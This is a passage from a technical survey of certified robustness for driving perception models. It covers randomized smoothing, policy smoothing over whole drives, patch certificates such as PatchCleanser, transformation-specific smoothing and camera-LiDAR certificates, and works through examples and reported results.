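The certificate then has to rule out only the unsafe labels, so the formula for the radius uses the unsafe label with the most votes instead of the runner-up. Suppose the noisy copies of an image give 50% of their votes to light rain, 45% to heavy rain and 5% to sunny. An ordinary certificate compares light rain with heavy rain and gives a radius of 0.06σ. If heavy rain counts as safe, the certificate compares light rain with sunny, and the radius is 0.82σ.

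The guarantee assumes that the smoothed model classifies the clean image correctly. If it classifies a snowy road as sunny, every label counts as safe, so a dangerous mistake gets an unlimited certificate. Before smoothing, the classifiers correctly classified 94.2% to 98.6% of clean images.

The controller's proof may not apply even when the label is safe, because the proof requires the true stiffness to be in the range the controller receives. If an attack changes the label from "light rain" to "snow", the controller receives 20,000 to 40,000 when the true value is at least 60,000. The car will probably drive slowly, but the proof no longer applies. One fix would be to give the controller every stiffness for which the label could be a safe answer. For "snow" that is the whole scale, 20,000 to 120,000, so the car would drive even more slowly.

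### Any size of attack, with a wider range

The version that estimates stiffness directly uses median smoothing. It assumes that the median for the clean image is never wrong by more than β, and it sets the range as

lower end = the smaller of (lower percentile, median − β)

upper end = the larger of (upper percentile, median + β)

The percentiles depend on the perturbation budget ε, as they do for steering angles. Yang and colleagues state that the result holds for any ε. A larger ε widens the range, and the controller slows the car until it is stable for every value in that range. The stability condition can always be met at zero speed, so in the extreme case the car stops.

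As published, however, the formula uses the clean image. On a clean image, the median plus or minus β contains the true stiffness by assumption, regardless of the attack. A car under attack has only the attacked image, and the formula can fail on that image. For example, if the clean median is 60,000, the true stiffness is 65,000 and β is 5,000, an attack might lower the median to 50,000, with percentiles at 40,000 and 60,000. The formula would then give a range of 40,000 to 60,000, which misses the true stiffness.

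The repair is to add β outside the percentiles:

from (lower percentile − β) to (upper percentile + β)

In the example this gives 35,000 to 65,000, which only just includes the true value. The method works because the percentiles for the attacked image must enclose the clean median if the attack is no larger than ε. The guarantee therefore still holds, but only for attacks up to ε, which the engineers chose in advance. If they choose a very large ε, the range includes every stiffness a road can have, and the camera adds no information.

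### What the friction tests found

Yang and colleagues tested the system on frames from CARLA and from two datasets of real driving, RTK and RobotCar. The table gives their instability score, where 0 means stable, for the version that classifies images. They used PGD to try to make the road look less slippery than it was.

| Images | No attack | PGD, no defence | PGD, σ = 0.25 | PGD, σ = 0.5 | PGD, σ = 1 |
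|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0 | 200 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| RTK | 0 | 37.5 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| RobotCar | 0 | 61.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 | 19.1 |

Smoothing helped in every case but never restored full stability. On the CARLA images, each doubling of the noise roughly doubled the average certified radius, which rose from 0.61 to 2.26 overall, but it also doubled the instability. The car was not safer with a larger certified radius, perhaps because the extra noise made more of the model's outputs wrong.

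The version that estimates stiffness did better. PGD raised its instability from 0 to 200 on all three collections, and smoothing brought it back to 0 at every noise level, with almost no loss of speed. But even without an attack, its speed was only 16 to 17, compared with 28 to 29 for the classifier (the study gives no unit). Yang and colleagues don't report which ε they used for the ranges, so the tests don't show how much a wide range reduces speed.

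The controller takes the car's position and heading as known, and the attack can change only the estimate of grip, whereas an attack on an end-to-end network such as PilotNet or UniAD changes the steering or the path itself. Grip is also unusually convenient to certify, because a low estimate is nearly always the cautious one. With steering, a shift to the left can be as dangerous as a shift to the right.

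### Certifying the outcome of a whole drive

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies only the final result and lets individual outputs change. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action from each observation and receives a reward over a complete run, called an episode. An end-to-end driving model is therefore a policy. The reward could be 1 for a drive without a collision and 0 otherwise.

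The smoothed policy adds fresh random noise to each image and acts on that single noisy copy. There is no vote, so it runs about as fast as the original network, and the 50-millisecond limit is no obstacle. The sampling takes place beforehand. Researchers run many complete episodes with noise but no attack, and measure the share p that succeed. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode of T frames:

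B = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²)

and the theorem guarantees that

chance of success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the bound for a single image, with the whole drive in place of the image. The proof is harder because the attacker can adapt. He can watch how the car reacted to the noise in one frame and choose the next perturbation accordingly, so the attacked images no longer form a cloud of the same shape as the clean ones. Kumar and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

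1. An attacker who makes random choices can do no better than one who always makes the best of those choices.
2. The noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the size of the attack matters, not which pixels or frames it uses. The attacker can therefore spend the last frame's budget one frame earlier and lose nothing. Repeating this moves the whole budget to one pixel value in the first frame.
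3. That is a single fixed shift, so the argument about a flat cut through the cloud applies again.

Suppose an attacker changes every image by an l2 norm of 0.1 for ten seconds, at 20 frames per second:

B = √(200 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.41

If σ is 0.5 and the noisy car completes 99% of its unattacked drives safely, the certified chance of a safe drive is

Φ(2.33 − 1.41/0.5) ≈ 31%

Even on PilotNet's small image, a perturbation of norm 0.1, spread evenly, changes each value by only about an eighth of a grey level. The table extends the example to other lengths of time, under the generous assumption that the unattacked car stays at 99% throughout.

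| Length of attack | Frames | Total budget B | Certified chance of a safe drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 0.45 | 92% |
| 5 seconds | 100 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10 seconds | 200 | 1.41 | 31% |
| 30 seconds | 600 | 2.45 | 0.5% |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 3.46 | 0.0002% |

Keeping the ten-second figure at 90% would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.35, more than the difference between black and white. The bound is so low partly because it also covers an attacker who puts the whole 1.41 into one critical frame. An attacker limited to 0.1 in each frame may be much less dangerous.

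### Where policy smoothing worked and where it failed

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two simple control tasks and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, which the policy played from greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. They ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate. In a version of Pong that ends after one point, which usually takes about 100 steps, the smoothed policy's certified score was higher than the undefended policy's score under a real attack.

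In the full game of Pong, which ends when one player reaches 21 points, the certificate was too weak to be useful. The theorem has to cover environments where one perturbation spoils everything that follows, whereas in Pong losing one point hardly affects the next. Driving is somewhere in between, because feedback removes most brief steering errors but nothing can undo a collision. A long drive has the same difficulty as a long game, because the attacker's total budget grows with the square root of the number of frames while the amount of noise the network can tolerate stays the same.

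Applying this to a driving model looks feasible for short drives. Ten thousand ten-second drives add up to about 28 hours of driving, which is manageable in CARLA. But the certificate would hold only for CARLA's roads and traffic, because p is measured there.

Later work has refined the method. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the total reward directly, whereas Kumar and colleagues bound the chance that it exceeds each of many thresholds. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to earn more reward under noise, because the noise lowers ordinary performance and so makes smoothed policies harder to use.

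### Following the car off its original path

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the attacker to a norm of ε in each frame, which allows a total of ε√H over H frames. One of their methods, CROP-GRE, uses this total to bound the median reward under attack. The median can't fall below the unattacked reward at the percentile

Φ(−ε√H/σ)

With the same numbers (0.1, 200 frames and σ = 0.5), this is the 0.23rd percentile. Allowing for sampling error, the certified median is about the 16th-worst result in 10,000 unattacked runs. If the noisy car crashed in 20 of those runs, the certificate would not rule out a crash in the typical attacked drive.

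Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the CROP-GRE bound does not hold against an adaptive attacker, because it requires the noise to be known in advance. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers the same noisy policy and total budget, so it should extend the bound to adaptive attackers.

Another of their methods, CROP-LoRE, does cover adaptive attackers and deals directly with the problem of changed images. The policy estimates the value of each possible action, averages the estimates over 10,000 noisy copies and takes the best action. A certificate then shows which other actions an attack of size ε might cause. From a given starting point, the method

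1. lists every action that the attack might cause,
2. tries each one in a simulator and records the new situation,
3. repeats this from every new situation until the run ends,
4. takes the lowest total reward it has found as the certified minimum.

Each branch gets new certificates for what the displaced car would observe there, so the search covers the drives that the attack could produce. But the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of frames. If the attacker can choose between two actions in each of 20 frames, one second of driving has about a million branches. Some of Wu and colleagues' searches took four to five days, even with shortcuts. The simulator must also respond the same way every time, which real traffic does not.

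The confidence falls as the search grows. Wu and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of error at each situation in which an attack could take place. With ten such situations, the confidence in the final result is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

CROP's one driving test used a simulator called Highway, where the policy reads a five-by-five table of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of images. It chooses among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. The CROP-LoRE search covered only ten decisions.

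The Atari tests were more encouraging. In Pong, the certified radius was small while the ball moved away and rose sharply as it approached the player's paddle, when each move mattered most. A frame without a useful certificate may therefore be harmless if any action would be acceptable at that moment. It is not known whether driving models show the same pattern before a junction or a pedestrian crossing.

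### Formal verification of the whole loop

Formal verification tries to prove that a vehicle stays safe from every starting position in a given set. At each time step, it calculates all the commands the network could give, then all the positions the vehicle could reach. If the network takes images as input, the calculation also needs a formula for what the camera would record at each position. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe the range of real images mathematically.

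In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a small image generator. The generator takes an aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers for variations such as the visibility of the centre line, and produces a grey picture of the runway. They joined the generator to the steering network and divided the possible inputs into 16,384 cells. They proved that an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would reach the area near the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there, if it started on the runway and pointed no more than 10 degrees off course.

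Unlike a certificate for a single frame, this proof covers the whole movement of the aircraft. But it holds only for pictures that the generator can produce, and an adversarial perturbation is designed to produce one that the generator cannot. Smoothing proves resistance to such perturbations, but it does not prove that the aircraft moves safely. Katz and colleagues left combining the two guarantees for later work.

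The networks have also been very small. The runway pictures had 8 by 16 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) extended this kind of analysis to an emergency braking system with convolutional and transformer layers, and treated several control steps as one large network. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels. Judging by its layer sizes, the controller in that paper has about 37,000 parameters, a seventh as many as PilotNet and about 1/270,000 as many as Alpamayo R1.

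In one test by Geng and colleagues, a car in CARLA starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle, at just over 6 m/s, and has to end up no more than 3.5 metres away without colliding. The analysis covered 20 steps, or two seconds. The proofs again apply to a learned substitute for the camera. In the braking test, simulated drives with the substitute differed from those with real camera frames by an average of 4.45% of the range of each quantity. Geng and colleagues found that most of the looseness in their calculated ranges came from the image networks, not the equations of motion. Tighter methods narrowed the braking ranges by about two thirds, but took around 50 to 80 times as long.

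## Certificates for patches, camera movement and several sensors

Physical attacks are far too large for an ordinary l2 certificate. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each changes by 0.5, half the distance from black to white, the norm is

√3,072 × 0.5 ≈ 28

The ImageNet certificates described earlier had radii between 0.5 and 3. A radius of 1 covers a change of 0.5 in all three colours of one pixel, but not the same change to two pixels. Covering the whole patch would require noise with a standard deviation of about 12, or 12 times the distance from black to white, even if the model gave the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies.

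Yet the patch covers only 2% of a 224 by 224 image. A certificate that limits the patch's area can allow any content inside it. Other physical changes are also large in the l2 norm but simple to describe. Brightening every value of the same image by 0.1 gives a norm of 39, although the attacker has chosen only one number. Several research groups have therefore designed certificates that each cover one kind of change.

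### Counting the views that a patch can reach

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) blanks out all of the image except a vertical band s pixels wide, instead of adding noise. The base model classifies the image once for every possible position of the band, and the most frequent answer becomes the prediction.

A patch m pixels wide overlaps only m + s − 1 of the bands. At worst it takes all of those votes from the winner and gives them to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if

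winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2 × (m + s − 1)

TransFuser's camera image is 704 pixels wide, which gives 704 bands. If the bands are 25 pixels wide, a patch 50 pixels wide and of any height overlaps 74 of them, so "straight" needs a lead of more than 148 votes to be certified.

There are few enough bands to run the classifier on every one, so the certificate is exact, with no failure probability. On CIFAR-10 this took 32 runs per image, compared with the 10,000 to 100,000 that random sampling needs. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with 83.8% accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, they certified only 13.9% of images, and clean accuracy was 44.6%. A narrow strip of a photograph often doesn't show enough to pick the right one of 1,000 categories.

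They tested only classifiers, but the same count would bound a steering angle. Suppose the car takes the median of the 704 angles, one per band. The patch can change at most 74 of them, so the median must stay between roughly the 39th and 61st percentiles of the original angles. That range would be narrow only if most bands gave similar angles, which seems doubtful because a band at the edge of the picture may show only a wall.

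### Hiding the patch under a mask

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, do the opposite and hide a small part of the image at a time. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and lays out masks so that at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. The defence then works like this:

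1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they don't, take each mask that gave a minority answer, keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the results match the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The defence is certain to work on an image if the model classifies the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, which means checking 666 masked images. Some mask hides the whole patch, and under that mask the attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, so the 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is in the minority, its mask has left some of the patch visible. One of the added masks then hides the patch and produces the right answer, so the wrong answer fails the agreement test. If the right answer is in the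 minority, the mask that hides the patch passes the test, because every pair that includes it gives the right answer. The defence therefore returns the majority answer only when it is right.

Unlike an l2 certificate, this one proves that the answer is correct. But checking it requires the correct label, so Xiang and colleagues use it to measure performance on test sets, not to guarantee answers for individual images in use.

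With a vision transformer, the defence certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 14.0% for derandomised smoothing. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the undefended model's. The certified share fell to 46.1% for patches covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% for those covering a quarter.

The version with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image, which is 13 frames of video at 20 frames per second. A faster version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masks in parallel on several graphics cards, or defending only some of the frames. Derandomised smoothing was slower, at 4.7 seconds on ImageNet, but *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) cut the time for this kind of defence to between two and five times that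 of an ordinary network.

### Small objects and wrong guesses about size

PatchCleanser has a more serious problem on a road. Suppose the car should brake for a distant pedestrian who fits inside a 32 by 32 square. At least one mask hides the pedestrian, and under that mask the model outputs "drive on". The pedestrian stays hidden when a second mask is added, so all 36 outputs in the second step are also "drive on", and the defence returns that output. The car would fail to brake even without an attack, unless something else in the picture called for braking.

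Derandomised smoothing has the same weakness, because only a few bands contain the pedestrian. The guarantee itself causes the problem, as it does with a large l2 radius, because it covers changes such as painting empty road over the pedestrian. A useful patch certificate for driving would have to assume patches smaller than the smallest object that matters.

The guarantee also disappears if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. Assuming too large a patch is safer and lowers the certified share only gradually. Uncertainty about shape lowers it more. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. Splitting one 2% square into two 1% squares lowered the share from 63.2% to 45.8%, since the defence then has to hide both. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) similarly argues that derandomised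 smoothing relies on assumptions about patch size and placement that often fail in practice.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-mask method to images with several labels, which suits a street scene better than a single label does. Its output is still a list of labels, so using the method to certify a planned path would take further work.

### Random brightness, blur and rotation

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) introduces transformation-specific smoothing for changes that affect the whole image but follow a formula with only a few parameters. The smoothed model takes a vote over copies of the image, each altered by a random amount of the same type of change the attack would make, such as a change in brightness.

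This works neatly when two changes in a row amount to one larger change. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. An attack therefore only shifts the distribution of random brightness, and the usual proof applies to one number instead of 150,528. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and 90% of the copies give the same answer, the certified change in brightness is

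0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.38

On a 224 by 224 image that corresponds to an l2 norm of about 149.

Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours using bell-shaped weights, behaves in the same way. Blurring twice adds up the squared widths of the two blurs. A blur can't be negative, so normal noise is a poor fit, and Li and colleagues found that exponential noise allows larger certificates. With an average squared width of μ, the certified limit is

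squared width < μ × ln(1 / (2 × (1 − pA)))

which is 1.6μ when 90% of the copies agree.

The brightness formula used in the proof doesn't exactly describe an overexposed camera image, because it puts no upper limit on pixel values, while a camera's values stop at white (1). For example, a pixel at 0.8 that brightens by 0.4 stops at 1, and darkening it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8.

### Why rotation is harder

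Rotating an image moves most pixels to positions between the points of the grid, and software fills the grid by averaging neighbouring values. This is interpolation, and it stops two changes from adding up to one. The effect is easiest to see in a single row of pixels with one white pixel in it. Moving the row by half a pixel twice blurs the white pixel, while moving it by a whole pixel at once keeps it sharp:

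half a pixel, twice: 0, 1, 0, 0 → 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 → 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25

one pixel, once: 0, 1, 0, 0 → 0, 0, 1, 0

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, had already identified interpolation and rounding as the main obstacle. If an attacker rotates the image by 15 degrees and the smoothed model adds random rotations, the model sees images that have been interpolated twice, so a vote over images rotated only once proves nothing about them.

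Li and colleagues avoid this problem by returning to ordinary pixel noise. They rotate the clean image to many closely spaced angles and calculate an l2 certificate at each one. They then prove an upper bound on the l2 distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest sampled one. If this bound is smaller than every certified radius, the whole range is certified. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 angles with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each, or up to about 5.6 million runs per image, although they often stopped early.

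The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search for the most harmful setting.

| Change | Certified | Smoothed model under attack | Ordinary model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
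| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Change of scale, up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing gives a proof and a large practical gain for brightness and blur. For rotation it gives a proof but hardly any gain, and for changes of scale the ordinary model did better under attack than the smoothed one. The pixel noise needed to bridge the gaps between sampled settings probably lowers accuracy more than the smoothing raises it.

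Newer methods are meant to cover changes that are harder to describe mathematically. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports a certified pixel accuracy of 84%, compared with 27% using ordinary noise, for a network that labels each pixel of a face image. Labelling the pixels of a street scene is a similar task, but the images vary much more.

### Moving the camera

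A camera on a car shakes, tilts under braking and drifts with the vehicle. Moving it changes the image in a way that no flat picture can reproduce, because near objects shift more than distant ones and can uncover what was behind them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, take the vote over views from randomly moved cameras. If t is the movement along each axis and θ the rotation about a fixed axis, the answer stays the same as long as

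√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²) < ½ × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Each σ is the spread of the random movements in one direction. With a spread of 10 centimetres along the line of sight and 90% agreement, the certificate covers movements of up to 13 centimetres along that line.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated room measuring 3 by 3 metres, with 20 kinds of object on a table and 120 test views. Their larger network had these results:

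| Movement of the camera | Accuracy without movement | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards, up to 10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways, up to 5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Up or down, up to 5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Turning left or right, up to 2.5 degrees | 99.2% | 96.7% |

They also put a camera on a real robot arm. Smoothing over ten views improved accuracy slightly for movements in every direction, but they did not calculate certificates for this experiment.

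Producing the extra views requires a dense 3D model of the scene, which in the simulated room had a point every 2.5 millimetres. A car would need a new model of this kind for every frame, covering the street and the other vehicles. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) uses far fewer 3D projections by adding the randomness to positions in the flat image.

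Other researchers avoid sampling. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that a certificate with a failure probability is inadequate for safety-critical uses, so it calculates firm limits on every pixel value. The movements covered can be extremely small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a task based on the same simulated room, with images of 32 by 56 pixels and camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) calculates the effect of camera movement on pixels without a simulator, and applies the method to a network that classifies runways. A homography relates two views of a flat surface, so the method suits a runway better than a street full of vehicles.

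What a certificate for a driving model should prove depends on the output and on why the camera moved. Camera motion smoothing makes sense for vibration, or for labels that should stay the same when the camera moves, such as "chair" or the colour of a traffic light. But a car that has drifted half a metre to the left should change its steering, so the certificate would have to show that the steering changes in the right direction. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) takes a step towards this by verifying the actions of a camera-guided robot instead of labels.

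### Camera and LiDAR together

A car with two kinds of sensor needs two kinds of noise, because a standard deviation that suits pixel values may be far too large or small for distances. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *COMMIT*, certify detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR and look for the vehicle ahead. They add noise with standard deviation σₓ to the image and σₚ to the LiDAR points, and take the median of the results. If a change to the scene moves the image by at most Mₓ and the points by at most Mₚ, both in the l2 norm, the median can't fall below the percentile

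Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

If Mₓ is 0.1, Mₚ is 0.2 and both standard deviations are 0.25, the limit is the 19th percentile of the noisy outputs. Doubling the LiDAR noise raises it to the 29th, which gives a tighter guarantee if the detector stays accurate under the extra noise. But Huang and colleagues used the same standard deviation for both sensors in their experiments, so the results don't show how much separate settings help.

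Huang and colleagues certify against physical changes, in which the vehicle ahead turns by up to 30 degrees either way or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. These changes are too large for any l2 certificate, so they split the range into small steps, such as a tenth of a degree, and certify each step with 1,000 noisy copies. The full range of angles takes 600,000 runs. The method assumes that within each step the images and LiDAR points differ most at the ends. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but did not prove it, whereas Li and colleagues proved the corresponding limit for rotated pictures.

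They tested five detectors in CARLA, using 62 scenes for each kind of change. All five detected the vehicle accurately in every scene before it moved. The table gives the share of scenes with a certificate. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "located" means the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 25°: detected / located | 10 to 15 m away: detected / located |
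|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% / 68% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100% / 0% | 85% / 0% |

Using two sensors helped, but not reliably. For vehicle turns of up to 30 degrees, Huang and colleagues report certified detection in all scenes with FocalsConv and certified location in 53% with CLOCs. No single detector achieved both results. FocalsConv had no certificates when the vehicle's distance varied over the full range.

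The zeros for location don't always mean that the detector failed. When the vehicle turned by up to 25 degrees, the smoothed MVX-Net located it correctly at every angle tested in every scene, but the certificate was too loose to prove this.

COMMIT certifies robustness to natural changes that affect the camera and LiDAR at once. An attacker who alters only the camera images is in one way an easier case, because the LiDAR points stay unchanged. The certificate then needs noise only on the images, so a model such as TransFuser could keep its LiDAR input clean. If the model relied enough on the LiDAR, its outputs might vary little even under heavy image noise. Testing this on an end-to-end model would be fairly simple, but the guarantee would not hold if the attacker could also interfere with the LiDAR.

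### Combining certificates

A real attack may combine several kinds of change, and separate certificates for each kind don't cover the combination. For example, a certificate for patches and another for brightness don't cover a patch on a bright day. Levine and Feizi found that their patch defence was somewhat less accurate than an undefended model when they attacked it with faint noise over the whole image.

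A certificate can cover some combinations of changes if the designer plans for them. Li and colleagues certified 26.6% of ImageNet images against a rotation of up to 30 degrees, a brightness change of up to 20% and any further perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 0.05. The further perturbation allows for an attacker who departs very slightly from the formula for rotation and brightness. Spread evenly over the whole image, a norm of 0.05 changes each pixel value by about a thirtieth of a grey level.

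### The dirt-like road patch

A patch certificate covers anything an attacker paints inside a single region of the image. The road patch of Sato and colleagues is such a region, so its faint grey marks need no special treatment. The difficulty is how much of the image the patch occupies.

Take a patch as wide as a lane (3.6 metres) and 36 metres long, seen by a camera 1.3 metres above the road. The image measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with the focal length of 960 pixels used earlier. A point on the road appears below the horizon by

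960 × 1.3 / distance

which gives these sizes for the smallest rectangle that encloses the patch:

| Distance to the near edge | Width | Height | Share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 173 pixels | 40 pixels | 0.3% |
| 10 m | 346 | 98 | 1.6% |
| 4 m | 864 | 281 | 12% |

The defender has to plan for the last row. Derandomised smoothing with bands of 25 pixels would need a lead of more than 1,776 votes out of 1,920, so almost every band would have to give the same answer. PatchCleanser would need masks that hide the lane ahead, and the model would have to choose correctly without that part of the image. On some roads, the kerb, the neighbouring lanes and the traffic might be enough. The proof doesn't require rectangular masks, so they could be shaped like a lane in perspective, which would leave more of these cues visible.

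Even then, the certificate would cover only one choice, such as "keep to the lane", in one frame, so the patch could still cause some drift over many frames.

### Blur caused by sound

Sound aimed at an image stabiliser blurs the whole picture, so patch certificates don't apply. Transformation-specific smoothing covers blur, but only Gaussian blur. A shaking lens smears the picture along its path instead, and smears don't add up in the same way. Averaging each pixel equally with its two neighbours in a row, and then doing it again, gives the weights

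1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9, 1/9

and not five equal weights, as a longer smear would. The mismatch is too large to treat as a small extra perturbation. For one row of a white line one pixel wide, the l2 distance between a three-pixel smear and a Gaussian blur of the same spread is about 0.2, four times the allowance of 0.05.

Camera motion smoothing doesn't cover motion blur either. It certifies that the prediction stays the same for sharp images taken from slightly different camera positions, but motion blur combines many such images into one.

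Li and colleagues' method for rotation could in principle certify a straight smear, because it works for any change in which pixel values vary smoothly with the parameters. *GSmooth* (2022) also extends smoothing to more complex changes of this kind. A smear has at least two parameters, length and direction. If each parameter needed as many samples as rotation did on CIFAR-10, one image would take about 309,000 sampled smears, each with its own set of noisy copies. A shake that curves or changes speed during the exposure would add more parameters, and the defender would have to know their range in advance.
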